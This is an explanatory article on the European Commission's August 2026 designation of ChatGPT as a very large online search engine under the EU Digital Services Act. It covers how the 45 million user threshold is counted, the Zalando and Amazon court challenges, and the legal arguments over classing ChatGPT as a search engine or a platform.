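# ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act

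## What the European Commission decided on 31 August 2026

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on the duties of online services to their users and the public. This made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot in the law's strictest tier, which also includes YouTube, Amazon's store and Google Search. The Commission added the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox to the same tier that day, as very large online platforms.

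The Commission designates a service because it has enough users in the EU, and the designation is not a judgment on whether the company has broken a rule. Designation means OpenAI will have to study and reduce the harms that its service may cause across society, pay for independent audits, and open some of its data to researchers. These duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, around the turn of the year, so they did not yet apply on 6 December 2026.

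### The law and its tiers

As an EU regulation, the DSA (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065) binds companies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. It entered into force on 16 November 2022, and most of it has applied since 17 February 2024. It builds on the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Digital Services Act* (2024), that directive left supervision to the country where a company had its seat and set up no way for national authorities to work together.

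The law covers "intermediary services", which carry or store information from other people. Article 3 lists three kinds: transmitting information (as an internet access provider does), caching it temporarily to speed up delivery, and hosting it at a user's request. The law applies to any company that offers such a service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 2 excludes services that are not intermediaries, and a chatbot that composes its own answers is less obviously an intermediary than a web host is.

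The DSA contains no list of forbidden content. Other EU and national laws settle what is illegal, and the DSA governs what services do about it. Article 8 also bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on providers to monitor everything they carry. The duties themselves grow with the kind and size of the service:

| Tier | Typical services | Examples of what the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
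| All intermediary services (Articles 11–15) | Internet access providers, caching services, and all the services below | Contact points for authorities and users, rules on terms and conditions, transparency reports |
| Hosting services (Articles 16–18) | Web hosting, cloud storage | A mechanism for reporting illegal content, reasons to users whose content the service removes |
| Online platforms (Articles 19–28, with more for marketplaces in Articles 29–32) | Social networks, app stores, marketplaces | A complaints system, a ban on manipulative design, limits on targeted advertising, protection of minors |
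| Very large online platforms and search engines (Articles 33–43) | Services with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, once the Commission has designated them | Risk assessment and mitigation, yearly independent audits, a public archive of advertisements, data access for researchers |

For a social network, the tiers are cumulative, so a very large one must meet every obligation in the table. Search engines fit less neatly. Article 3(j) defines them separately without classifying them as transmission, caching or hosting services. A few provisions name them expressly, such as the duty in Article 24(2) to publish user numbers, but much of the platform tier applies only to online platforms. The label "very large online search engine" therefore does not by itself make the platform rules on, for example, complaints or manipulative design apply. Companies have to work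 out which rules apply to each of their services. *What are the obligations for service providers?*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, warns that one business with several services may belong in more than one category.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) explains in its recitals, the preamble to the law, why size matters. It says that very large services can cause risks to society that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller ones, and that these risks may have a disproportionate effect once a service reaches about a tenth of the EU's population. Recital 76 sets that threshold at 45 million users. Recital 75 adds a reason specific to search engines, their "critical role in locating and making information retrievable online", and extends the top-tier duties to them as far as those duties are applicable.

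### Who applies it

The Commission addressed its decision to OpenAI Ireland Limited, OpenAI's main establishment in the EU. Because the company is in Ireland, the national authority involved in its supervision is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator and Digital Services Coordinator. Each member state has such a coordinator, which is responsible for the DSA on its territory. The coordinator for Reddit and Roblox is the Dutch Authority for Consumers and Markets.

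The coordinator in the home country is the main supervisor for most services, but the Commission takes over that role for very large ones. The coordinator still supervises what EUbusiness calls "non-systemic issues". OpenAI's main supervisor under the DSA therefore changes from the Irish coordinator to the Commission. The coordinators and the Commission work together through the European Board for Digital Services.

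### ChatGPT before the designation

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot originally answered from patterns its language model had learned in training, with no access to current web pages. In October 2024, OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT. For some prompts, it now looks up web pages and composes an answer from them, with links, while for others it still answers from the model alone. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service".

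The DSA already applied to ChatGPT before the August decision. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine (2026) note that the Commission, and OpenAI in its transparency reports, have treated the chatbot as subject to the general search engine obligations since 2024. Vermeulen and Lemoine work at AWO, a Brussels agency that advises on technology policy, and had argued in 2023 that ChatGPT could count as a search engine.

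OpenAI's help pages show what it did under those obligations. Its page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* directs authorities to an online portal, gives users a separate contact point (an AI chat window), and links to a form for reporting illegal content. OpenAI cites Article 16 as the basis for the form, although that article applies to hosting services. The company also publishes the average monthly number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search feature. The latest figure is about 185.6 million, for the six months to 30 September 2026.

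### The decision and what triggered it

According to the European Commission's announcement of 31 August, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the three services met the threshold for designation because each had declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT declared 159.1 million. It is the third service designated as a very large search engine, after Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, both designated in April 2023. The three additions bring the top tier to 28 services.

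The Commission had little discretion. Under Article 33(4), it "shall" designate a search engine or platform that reaches the threshold, after consulting the member state where the provider is established or taking into account information from that state's coordinator. It may rely on the user number the provider publishes, and the provision does not require evidence of harm. Under Article 33(5), the Commission must likewise end a designation once a service has stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year.

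Designating a service and accusing it of breaking the rules are separate steps. The European Commission's list of very large services, updated on 6 November 2026, shows that Wikipedia was designated in April 2023 and has faced no enforcement step since. On 27 May 2025 the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, after determining that it had fewer than 45 million users, and opened formal proceedings against it the same day. ChatGPT's entry contains only the designation.

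The announcement also mentions risks that OpenAI must now assess and mitigate, including those to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, as well as the spread of illegal content. These come from Article 34, which sets the same list for every very large service, and the Commission recited them in a single sentence covering ChatGPT, a discussion forum and a gaming platform popular with children. The sentence is therefore not a finding about ChatGPT in particular. The Commission may well come to think that ChatGPT endangers minors or distorts elections, but it would have to establish that in separate proceedings.

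The statement from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, is consistent with this reading because both of her remarks are based on reach. In the Commission's full press release, she said that the three services would be "held to a higher standard of scrutiny and accountability", in line with their large impact on citizens and society, and that the Commission would not hesitate to designate any other platform that meets the threshold. According to the press release, the Commission also gains powers to investigate the functions behind the services and, where applicable, "any related system".

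The additional obligations for the top tier require OpenAI to examine how its service might spread illegal content and then choose reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. Faster removal is one of many measures that Article 35 suggests. *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, a Financial Times report in the Irish Times, blurred what is new by giving "removing illegal content" as an example of the additional obligations.

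The Commission's legal reasoning is not yet public. The list of 6 November still marked the text of the ChatGPT decision as "not yet available". This is common, and the decisions designating the shopping platform Temu (May 2024) and WhatsApp (January 2026) carried the same mark. Until the text appears, the public explanation of why a chatbot counts as a search engine is two sentences in the press release, to the effect that ChatGPT qualifies because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web".

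### Ten months from the number to the decision

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT was still just under the DSA's user threshold. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported OpenAI's figure of 41.3 million for the six months to March. OpenAI's next figure, published on 22 October 2025, was an average of 120.4 million monthly users, more than two and a half times the threshold.

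Size is only half of the test, because Article 33 applies only to online platforms and online search engines. The Commission's first response was cautious. According to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, the Commission was "assessing" the user number and said that large AI models could come under the DSA if a company built them into another service. ChatGPT did not obviously fit that description because it is a standalone product.

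Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament in a written answer dated 2 February 2026 that the Commission aimed to finish the process in the first quarter of the year, without prejudging the outcome. Stieffatre's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform' under DSA* quoted an unnamed Commission source who said that the process was heading towards a formal designation and that "ChatGPT is like a search engine". The Commission later designated ChatGPT as a search engine, not as a platform as the article's title had suggested.

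The Commission made no decision in the first quarter. On 10 April (date from PYMNTS, 2026), it was still examining the matter. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that whether large language models fall within the DSA needed analysis on a "case-by-case basis", GDN Online reported. OpenAI said only that it had published its search numbers in line with existing obligations. At the end of April, the company raised the figure to about 159 million. Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*, described the Commission as still undecided.

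On 29 July, Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the plan, that the Commission would designate ChatGPT's search function and Roblox as soon as August. Regnier would say only that a designation was "definitely possible" and could come "sooner or later" (Stan, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU's strictest platform rules*). The decision came on 31 August, five months after the target Virkkunen had given Parliament. ChatGPT's user numbers had been high enough since October, so the delay was most likely due to the question of how to classify it, though the Commission's announcement does not discuss this. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was preparing to meet the additional requirements.

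### When the extra duties start

Published accounts give three different deadlines. The Commission's announcement says "by January 2027", the Financial Times report in The Irish Times says the end of December, and Hajdari's Euronews article, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, says the end of November.

Hajdari gives the correct four-month period but mistakenly says it finishes at the end of November, perhaps by counting August as the first month. Under Article 33(6), the top-tier obligations apply from four months after the Commission notifies the provider of its decision, and the end of November is only three months after 31 August.

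The December and January dates are compatible because the four months start when OpenAI is notified. The Commission must send the notification "without undue delay", but it need not reach the company on the day of the press release. The period ends on 31 December 2026 if OpenAI received the notification on 31 August, and in early January if it arrived some days later. The announcement does not give the notification date, so the public record places the end of the period only around the turn of the year. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the obligations start in January 2027, and *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the same month.

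Article 34 requires OpenAI to have carried out its first risk assessment by the date the obligations start to apply, so the company has to begin work before then. OpenAI's first transparency report under the stricter rules is due within two months after that date.

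## How the 45 million user threshold is counted

OpenAI supplied the user figure behind ChatGPT's designation. Article 24(2) of the DSA required online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly active recipients in the EU by 17 February 2023 and at least every six months after that. Under Article 24(3), the Commission and the national coordinator can ask a provider for a more recent figure or for an explanation of its calculation.

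Users count toward the threshold if they are "active recipients". Article 3(q) defines an active recipient of a search engine as someone who has submitted a query and "been exposed to information indexed and presented on its online interface". (Indexing web pages means cataloguing them so that a search can find them.) For online platforms, Article 3(p) requires no query; seeing content that the platform hosts and disseminates is enough.

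Under Recital 77, users count even if they have no account and click on nothing, because viewing the results is use of the service. Providers should count someone who uses both the app and the website only once, if they can tell it is the same person. Owning a website that appears in the results does not make someone a user. Providers may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking, and the law does not require them to track people online to get the number right.

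The average covers the previous six months. A provider counts the different people who used the service in each month, adds up the six totals and divides by six. Each person counts once a month, however often they search. Someone who searches in only one month adds a sixth as much to the average as someone who searches in all six. For a fast-growing service, the published figure will therefore be lower than the number of people using it by the end of the period.

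Once the average reaches 45 million, the Commission can start the designation procedure in Article 33. The General Court's judgment in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) describes the procedure for Amazon's store. Amazon published a figure above the threshold on 17 February 2023. Five days later, the Commission sent Amazon its preliminary findings and told Luxembourg, where the company running the store has its seat, that it intended to designate the store. Luxembourg had no objections, Amazon did not dispute that it met the requirements, and the Commission adopted its decision on 25 April. The procedure took less than ten weeks, compared with ten months for ChatGPT.

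A company cannot avoid designation by withholding its user numbers. Article 33(4) allows the Commission to rely on any other available information, but the Commission must then give the provider ten working days to respond.

### Why 45 million

Under Article 33(2), the European Commission must reset the threshold to a tenth of the EU's population if that population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. The Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), a report to the other EU institutions, found that the population had grown by only 2.7 million, whereas a 5% change would be more than 20 million.

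The reasons for setting the threshold at a tenth of the EU's population are mostly practical, since a service with 45 million users is not fundamentally different from one with 44 million. Recital 76 calls the number an "operational threshold". When the Commission drafted the law, it considered qualitative criteria, such as a platform's effect on society and the economy. It rejected them because arguing each case separately would have made designation slower, more expensive and less predictable.

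The Commission can apply a user threshold very quickly. According to its report, the fashion retailer Shein opened its site to outside sellers in the EU in June 2023 and reported 108 million users in February 2024. The Commission designated it two months later. In the report, the Commission concluded that the threshold was well calibrated, but it was less sure that the legal categories of platform and search engine would remain adequate. It said that generative AI might lead it to revisit them in its next evaluation of the DSA, due by 17 November 2027.

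### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published these averages for ChatGPT search in the EU:

| Six months to | Average monthly active recipients | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

Search Engine Land reported that the average was only 11.2 million in the period before the table starts. Growth has slowed a lot since then. The average nearly tripled between the first two rows, then rose by 32% and then by 17%.

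ChatGPT search was designated on a figure of 159.1 million users, about a third more than Bing (119 million) and a little under half as many as Google Search (364 million). These comparisons are rough. The European Commission publishes all three figures in its list of designated services, but notes that they are the providers' own and that publishing them does not mean it accepts the method behind them. LinkedIn's entry shows the problem, with 45.2 million logged-in users and, separately, 132.5 million logged-out site visits. The second figure counts visits rather than people, and on the first alone LinkedIn would only just reach the threshold.

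The Commission published guidance on counting in 2023, and Article 33(3) allows it to set a binding method in a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It had not done so by September 2025, when the law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) pointed out that different providers' figures are not necessarily comparable. This hardly matters for ChatGPT's designation, because OpenAI would have to have overstated its user count by a factor of three and a half for the true number to fall below 45 million. A company also has little reason to inflate a figure that subjects it to stricter regulation.

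### Who counts when the model decides whether to search

The Commission's list gives a user figure for "ChatGPT", but OpenAI counts only the users of ChatGPT's search features. OpenAI's notice gives no EU figure for all ChatGPT users and does not explain how the company decides who has used search.

Users of a conventional search engine know when they are searching. ChatGPT users can ask for a web search, but ChatGPT can also run one automatically, so two people might ask similar questions and only one get an answer based on web pages. Whether someone counts as an active recipient in a given month can therefore depend on whether the software ran a search automatically, and OpenAI can change how often that happens. Some of the growth in the table may come from more frequent automatic searches for people who were already using ChatGPT. The published averages don't distinguish this from growth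 due to new users.

The law counts people rather than prompts, so a person who gets just one answer that uses search is included in that month's total, even if the model answered everything else they asked from its training. Regular users are likely to trigger at least one search a month, while occasional users are the most likely to be left out. The number of search users may therefore be closer to the total number of users than it first seems.

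Lorente and Gardhouse, who have written on how the DSA should apply to chatbots, argue for counting all of ChatGPT's users. Recital 77 gives this view some support, because it describes a search engine's active recipients as those who view information on its interface, without requiring that the information come from an index. Another, practical reason to count everyone is that all users type into the same box and often cannot tell beforehand whether the model will search.

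The word "indexed" in Article 3(q) makes it hard to count users who only receive answers from ChatGPT's model. They have submitted a query and seen information, but the system has not looked anything up in an index. Web pages may have been in the model's training data, but training on them is different from retrieving them for an answer. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override their wording, so Recital 77 probably cannot remove the indexing requirement. OpenAI's narrower count therefore looks easier to defend on the current wording.

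A strict reader could object that even a searched answer is new text written by the model, not the indexed information itself. On a related question, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that a service that synthesises answers can be a search engine, because classification should depend on what the service does.

The choice between the two counts did not affect the designation, because ChatGPT passes the threshold on the narrower one. It could still affect how much OpenAI pays, because very large services fund their own supervision through an annual fee that, under Recital 101, should be proportionate to the number of active recipients.

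### Zalando's challenge to the count

The nearest precedent for a service that is only partly covered by the DSA is the dispute over Zalando, a German online fashion shop that sells its own stock alongside products from outside sellers. Only the outside sellers' part is an online platform, because it is the only part where Zalando stores information provided by others. Zalando had more than 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 30 million counted, a figure it calculated from the outside sellers' share of the value of sales.

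The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected Zalando's challenge to its designation on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), the count depended on how many people had seen the outside sellers' information, whether or not they bought anything. Zalando could not say which of its visitors had seen it. When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same item, they shared one product page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing, for example, a size. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million visitors as having seen the sellers' information.

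Zalando also complained that the law was too vague about how to count users, but the Court disagreed. According to A&L Goodbody's summary of the ruling, Article 24(2) lets each provider choose a reliable method that does not underestimate its users, and the lack of a delegated act does not make the rule unlawful. If other companies count badly, they may be breaching the DSA, but that does not show that the DSA is defective.

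This judgment does not establish that every ChatGPT user must be counted, because the Court relied on Zalando's inability to separate its users, and OpenAI already counts search users separately. The presumption would help the Commission only if it found that OpenAI's method for separating them was unreliable.

Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 13 November 2025. According to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026), Zalando argues, among other things, that the General Court wrongly presumed that users had seen the sellers' content and reversed the burden of proof. Zalando publishes two user figures, 74.5 million for its own retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. It remains designated even though the second figure is well below the threshold.

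### Amazon's challenge to the threshold

Amazon accepted that it had enough users but challenged the threshold itself. It argued that Article 33(1) breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights by imposing the DSA's strictest duties on large marketplaces. The General Court dismissed the case on 19 November 2025.

The General Court agreed that the duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, since they can be costly and force a company to reorganise its work, but it found the interference justified. EU lawmakers have broad discretion over complex economic and social choices, so Amazon had to show that the measure was manifestly inappropriate. Pointing to a less burdensome alternative was not enough.

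Amazon had also argued that marketplaces cannot pose "systemic" risks because, unlike banks, they are not interconnected in a way that lets one's failure spread to others. The Court answered that the DSA addresses risks to society that could affect a significant part of the EU's population. A single marketplace can pose such risks, for instance by exposing a very large number of people to dangerous products.

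This reasoning would make it hard for OpenAI to challenge the threshold by arguing that user numbers are a crude measure of danger. The Court has already accepted a crude measure because it is workable. Neither judgment deals with the definition of a search engine, so the reasoning would not prevent OpenAI from arguing that ChatGPT isn't one.

Amazon has also appealed, and the Commission has cross-appealed. In *Digital Services Act: summary and links*, Steve Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, listed both the Zalando and Amazon appeals as pending in February 2026.

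### How a designation ends

A service must stay below the threshold for a full year to lose its designation, so one six-month average below it is not enough. The extra duties end four months after the Commission notifies the provider that the designation has ended.

Stripchat, the pornography site that left the tier in 2025, had asked the Commission to remove it. The site still had to meet its general DSA duties, including protecting minors, and the Cyprus Radiotelevision Authority took over its supervision, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA*.

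Stripchat's operator still wanted the original designation annulled. In November 2025, it told EU judges that new user data showed the site should never have been in the top tier (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). An annulment would go further than the termination, which applied only to the future.

To lose its designation, ChatGPT would have to lose about three-quarters of its search users in the EU, from its latest average of 185.6 million, and stay below the threshold for a year.

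## Why ChatGPT was classed as a search engine and not a platform

The Commission could designate ChatGPT only as an online platform or an online search engine, and EU lawmakers had completed both definitions shortly before OpenAI released the chatbot. The search engine definition fits ChatGPT fairly well when it searches the web, although it has long been unclear what kind of intermediary a search engine is. The platform definition probably fits only the public catalogue of custom chatbots that users build on ChatGPT.

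### The Commission's explanation

The European Commission had still not published the decision in early November. Its press release says briefly that ChatGPT is a search engine because it can search the web, and gives no further reasoning. The Commission classed Reddit and Roblox as platforms because they let users "disseminate third-party content to the public". It did not say whether any part of ChatGPT does this too.

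Before the designation, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reported that an unnamed Commission source likened ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send users to a website if they ask. The source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is on X. The Commission can supervise Grok through X, which is already a designated platform, but ChatGPT is a standalone product and needed its own designation.

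The press release also calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", but people use "hybrid" in different ways. The Commission seems to mean that ChatGPT searches to answer some prompts but not others. Some academics mean that it is a mixture of search engine and platform. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* reports that João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, thinks ChatGPT is also somewhat like a publisher because it produces its own content. The DSA has no category for publishers.

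### Queries, websites and results

Under Article 3(j), an online search engine is an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language. The query can be on any subject, in the form of a keyword, voice request, phrase or other input. The service must return results "in any format in which information related to the requested content can be found".

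A ChatGPT prompt is a query in this sense. The definition concerns what a service allows its users to do, so a service can meet it even if many prompts, such as a request for a poem, have nothing to do with searching. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a 2025 figure that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so search is not a marginal function.

Vermeulen and Lemoine based their early case for the search engine label on the words "in principle, all websites" in Article 3(j). In 2023, when OpenAI was about to launch a version of ChatGPT with web access, they argued that this would give the chatbot exactly the capability the article describes. Their case has become stronger since then, because OpenAI has built search into the main product and users can make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine.

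ChatGPT does not search the whole web. It relies on outside search providers and material from OpenAI's partners, and publishers can keep their sites out of its results. Lorente and Gardhouse answer that the words "in principle" in Article 3(j) allow for such gaps. Google's index contains about 400 billion documents out of trillions of web pages, and nobody doubts that Google Search is a search engine. Their reading seems right. The use of outside providers should not matter either, because Article 3(j) does not require a search engine to own the index it searches. A chatbot that could search only a company's help pages would not meet the definition.

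More people have disputed whether ChatGPT returns "results". In *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, Jahangir (2025) quotes Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, who found the proposed designation surprising. Barata distinguishes tools that only help people search from those that deliver "elaborated answers, even if originally based on search". On this view, only some features of ChatGPT count as search, and applying the label more widely would distort the idea of a search engine.

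The wording of Article 3(j) is against Barata. The phrase "in any format" is about as broad as possible, and the definition does not require a list of links or expect users to read the sources themselves. Barata's distinction would also cause problems for Google and Bing, which now put AI-written summaries in their search results. Those summaries are elaborated answers based on search, and it would be odd if a search engine partly stopped being one whenever it displayed them.

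Barata is right that the definition needs a limit, because any chatbot would be a search engine if every informative reply counted as a search result. But the requirement to search websites already provides that limit. An answer that ChatGPT writes from its training alone is much harder to call a search result, even if it is short and plain.

### Recital 119 of the AI Act

Recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems and the models behind them, says that an AI system can be used to provide an online search engine. It gives the example of a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge, and then generates "a single output that combines different sources of information".

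The recital comes close to describing ChatGPT's search function, and it repeats the DSA's phrase about websites. It also answers Barata's objection fairly directly, because the lawmakers were considering a chatbot that merges its sources into one answer and still thought it could be a search engine.

The recital is in the preamble of a different law, adopted almost two years after the DSA, so it can help a court interpret Article 3(j) but cannot widen it. It also applies only "to the extent that" a chatbot performs searches. Lorente and Gardhouse use the recital to support a technology-neutral reading that would also cover ChatGPT's answers from training, arguing that a model that supplies facts from its training does much the same job as an index. The recital does not go that far. If anything, its wording suggests that lawmakers saw the search itself as the reason for treating a chatbot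 as a search engine.

### The trouble with "intermediary"

Under Article 3(j), a search engine must be an intermediary service, which is the hardest part of the definition to apply. Article 3(g) recognises only three kinds of intermediary service: "mere conduit" (transmission), caching and hosting. The law does not specify which kind a search engine is.

EU legislators deliberately left open how search engines fit into the DSA's liability rules. During the negotiations, the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, wanted to name search engines as intermediaries and give them the same protection from liability as caching services, but the final law left this out. Under Recital 28, search engines can benefit from the liability exemptions to the extent that they qualify as conduit, caching or hosting services. Whether they qualify depends on the service's technical functions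 and is decided case by case, according to Recital 29.

Barata's other objection, he told Jahangir, is that ChatGPT does not seem to fit any of the three categories. He said that much depends on this first classification.

Lorente and Gardhouse reply that search engines are hosting services. A host stores information that users provide and ask it to store. Search engines store queries to personalise results, and Lorente and Gardhouse argue that people implicitly request this storage because a modern search engine cannot work as expected without it. They also note that the DSA often treats search engines and platforms together, as in the duty to publish user numbers, and every platform is a host. In *Searching for Answers*, written for Verfassungsblog, Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi make a similar argument about the feedback that chatbots store to tailor their answers.

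This is plausible for ChatGPT's conversation history, since people return to old chats and expect to find them. It is less convincing for search engines in general, because someone who types a query into Google is asking for results, and Google keeps the query largely for its own purposes. It is also less convincing for ChatGPT's "temporary" chats. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, OpenAI keeps these for 30 days, but a user who chooses a temporary chat has hardly asked for it to be stored. Recital 28 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that all search engines are hosts, because "to the extent that" implies that some may not be.

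Barata's argument that ChatGPT cannot be a search engine because it fits none of the three categories of intermediary service may well apply to Google Search too. Yet lawmakers defined search engines, set a user threshold for them and placed them in the top tier. A court would almost certainly reject a reading that left these provisions with nothing to apply to. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi note that the Commission designated Google Search and Bing as intermediary services in 2023 despite the gap in Article 3(g).

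OpenAI could still point out that ChatGPT writes its answers, while a conventional search engine such as Google mostly passes on other people's titles, excerpts and links. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo explain that EU law gave intermediaries a special status because they lack editorial control over what they carry. A service that creates its own content is a content provider, which the DSA's categories do not cover. This would probably be OpenAI's best argument if it challenged its designation. The Commission could reply that ChatGPT search still acts as an intermediary between its users and the owners of the websites it draws on and links to.

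### Reading the definition by its purpose

Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi would settle these doubts by looking at what ChatGPT does for its users. They argue that the DSA is a law about risk, so its categories should follow a service's function. People increasingly use chatbots instead of search engines, and leaving chatbots out would put form above function.

Much of their evidence is economic. They cite a Reuters Institute finding that publishers expect their search traffic to fall by 43% over three years, and a finding by the company TollBit that click-through rates from chatbots were 95.7% lower than from traditional search. They also cite the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X €120 million, in which the Commission took a "functional approach" to the word "provider".

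The figures are a good reason for wanting ChatGPT in the top tier, but they don't show that Article 3(j) covers it. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi connect the two by mistakenly saying that designation depends on identifying systemic risks. Article 33 requires only the right kind of service and enough users, and the risk assessment comes afterwards. The low click-through rates also weaken the explanation from the Commission's unnamed source, because if hardly anyone follows ChatGPT's links, sending people to websites is not a very good description of what it does. The X decision concerns the meaning of "provider" rather than "search engine", but it suggests that the Commission is comfortable with this style of interpretation.

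The functional argument works best as a supplement to the text of the DSA. When ChatGPT searches the web for an answer, the words "in any format" in the Act's definition of a search engine already lead to the same result. The case for covering its other answers would have to rest almost entirely on the functional argument.

### Testing ChatGPT against the platform definition

Article 3(i) defines an online platform as a hosting service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request. Recital 14 explains that dissemination to the public means making information easily accessible to users in general, a potentially unlimited number of people, without further action by the person who provided it. It does not matter whether anyone looks at the information. A service that requires registration can still qualify if it admits people automatically.

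Philipp Hacker and colleagues objected in 2023 that large generative models fall outside the definition of hosting. As Lorente and Gardhouse report the argument, users request information from a model but provide hardly any, because the model produces the text. Hacker and colleagues relied on a 2011 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a marketplace could lose a host's protection by not staying neutral, for instance by promoting users' offers. A company whose model writes the text is far more involved than one that promotes text written by someone else.

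Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the model's answers. They argue that the objection overlooks what users put into ChatGPT, which has to be tested separately:

- **Prompts and uploaded files.** Users provide these, and OpenAI stores them. On Lorente and Gardhouse's reading that makes ChatGPT a host, but an ordinary chat is private, so there is no dissemination to the public and no platform.
- **Shared conversations.** A user can create a link that opens a conversation to anyone who has the address. Lorente and Gardhouse think this falls just short, since ChatGPT has no public directory or feed where others could come across the conversation. Recital 14 supports them, because the user still has to pass the link on. They note that Meta has begun to show some users' chatbot conversations publicly, and a similar feature in ChatGPT could change the result.
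- **Public custom GPTs.** A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a paying user has set up with extra instructions and files. Its maker can publish it in a searchable catalogue, where any registered user can open it. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that these GPTs meet the platform definition.

The conclusion about GPTs is mostly convincing, because the maker provides the name, the description and the instructions, asks OpenAI to store them, and chooses to make the GPT public. However, people who use a GPT mainly read what the model writes. The maker's instructions and files shape those answers but are not shown to users, so the information that OpenAI disseminates at the maker's request may be little more than the catalogue entry.

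OpenAI could also rely on an exception in Article 3(i). A service is not a platform if the dissemination is only a minor feature of another service, cannot for objective and technical reasons be used without that service, and is not a way of avoiding the rules. Recital 13 gives the example of the comments section of an online newspaper. Custom GPTs run only inside ChatGPT, which helps OpenAI's case. But people visit the catalogue to find what other users have made, and in that respect it is more like an app store than a comments section.

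OpenAI appears to take seriously the possibility that ChatGPT is a platform. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the GPT catalogue as a separate item, next to ChatGPT Search, ChatGPT, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. The catalogue includes a section of GPTs selected by OpenAI and a leaderboard of popular ones. The company says that it reports under Article 24(1), which binds only platforms, and that users can challenge certain moderation decisions under Article 20, another platform rule. This does not amount to an admission that ChatGPT is a platform, because the report covers all five services together without specifying which rule applies to which. The developer forum, where people post publicly, could by itself explain why OpenAI follows the platform rules.

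Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that ChatGPT as a whole is a cross between a search engine and a platform, and that OpenAI should assess the risks of both. They quote the Commission's remark in a 2025 report that the two categories are "becoming more and more intertwined". But under Recital 15 of the DSA, when a company provides several services, each set of rules applies only to the services within its scope. The GPT catalogue could therefore be classed as an online platform and ChatGPT's search function separately as a search engine.

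The Commission also had a practical reason to classify ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI had published a user figure for search that was more than three times the threshold, while Lorente and Gardhouse found that precise user numbers for GPTs were unknown. They suggest that everyone who submits a prompt might count as a user if ChatGPT were a platform, because Article 3(p) includes people who ask a platform to host information. To designate ChatGPT on that basis, the Commission would have had to win the argument about implied requests for storage before counting users, a step it could skip by classifying ChatGPT as a search engine.

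### Whether a platform label would have shielded OpenAI from liability

After the designation, The Next Web gave another reason for avoiding the platform label. Article 6 protects hosts, which include all platforms, from liability for information they store at a user's request, provided that they do not know it is illegal or act quickly against it once they do. The Next Web argued that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that the model's output is third-party material that OpenAI merely stores, which would have given the company a valuable legal defence.

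The argument infers too much about the content from the type of service. A company can host some of the information on its service and write the rest. Zalando's shop is a platform for outside sellers' listings, but that does not protect Zalando from liability for how it describes its own stock. The exemption in Article 6 covers only information "provided by a recipient of the service", and under Recital 18 the exemptions do not apply to information from the provider itself.

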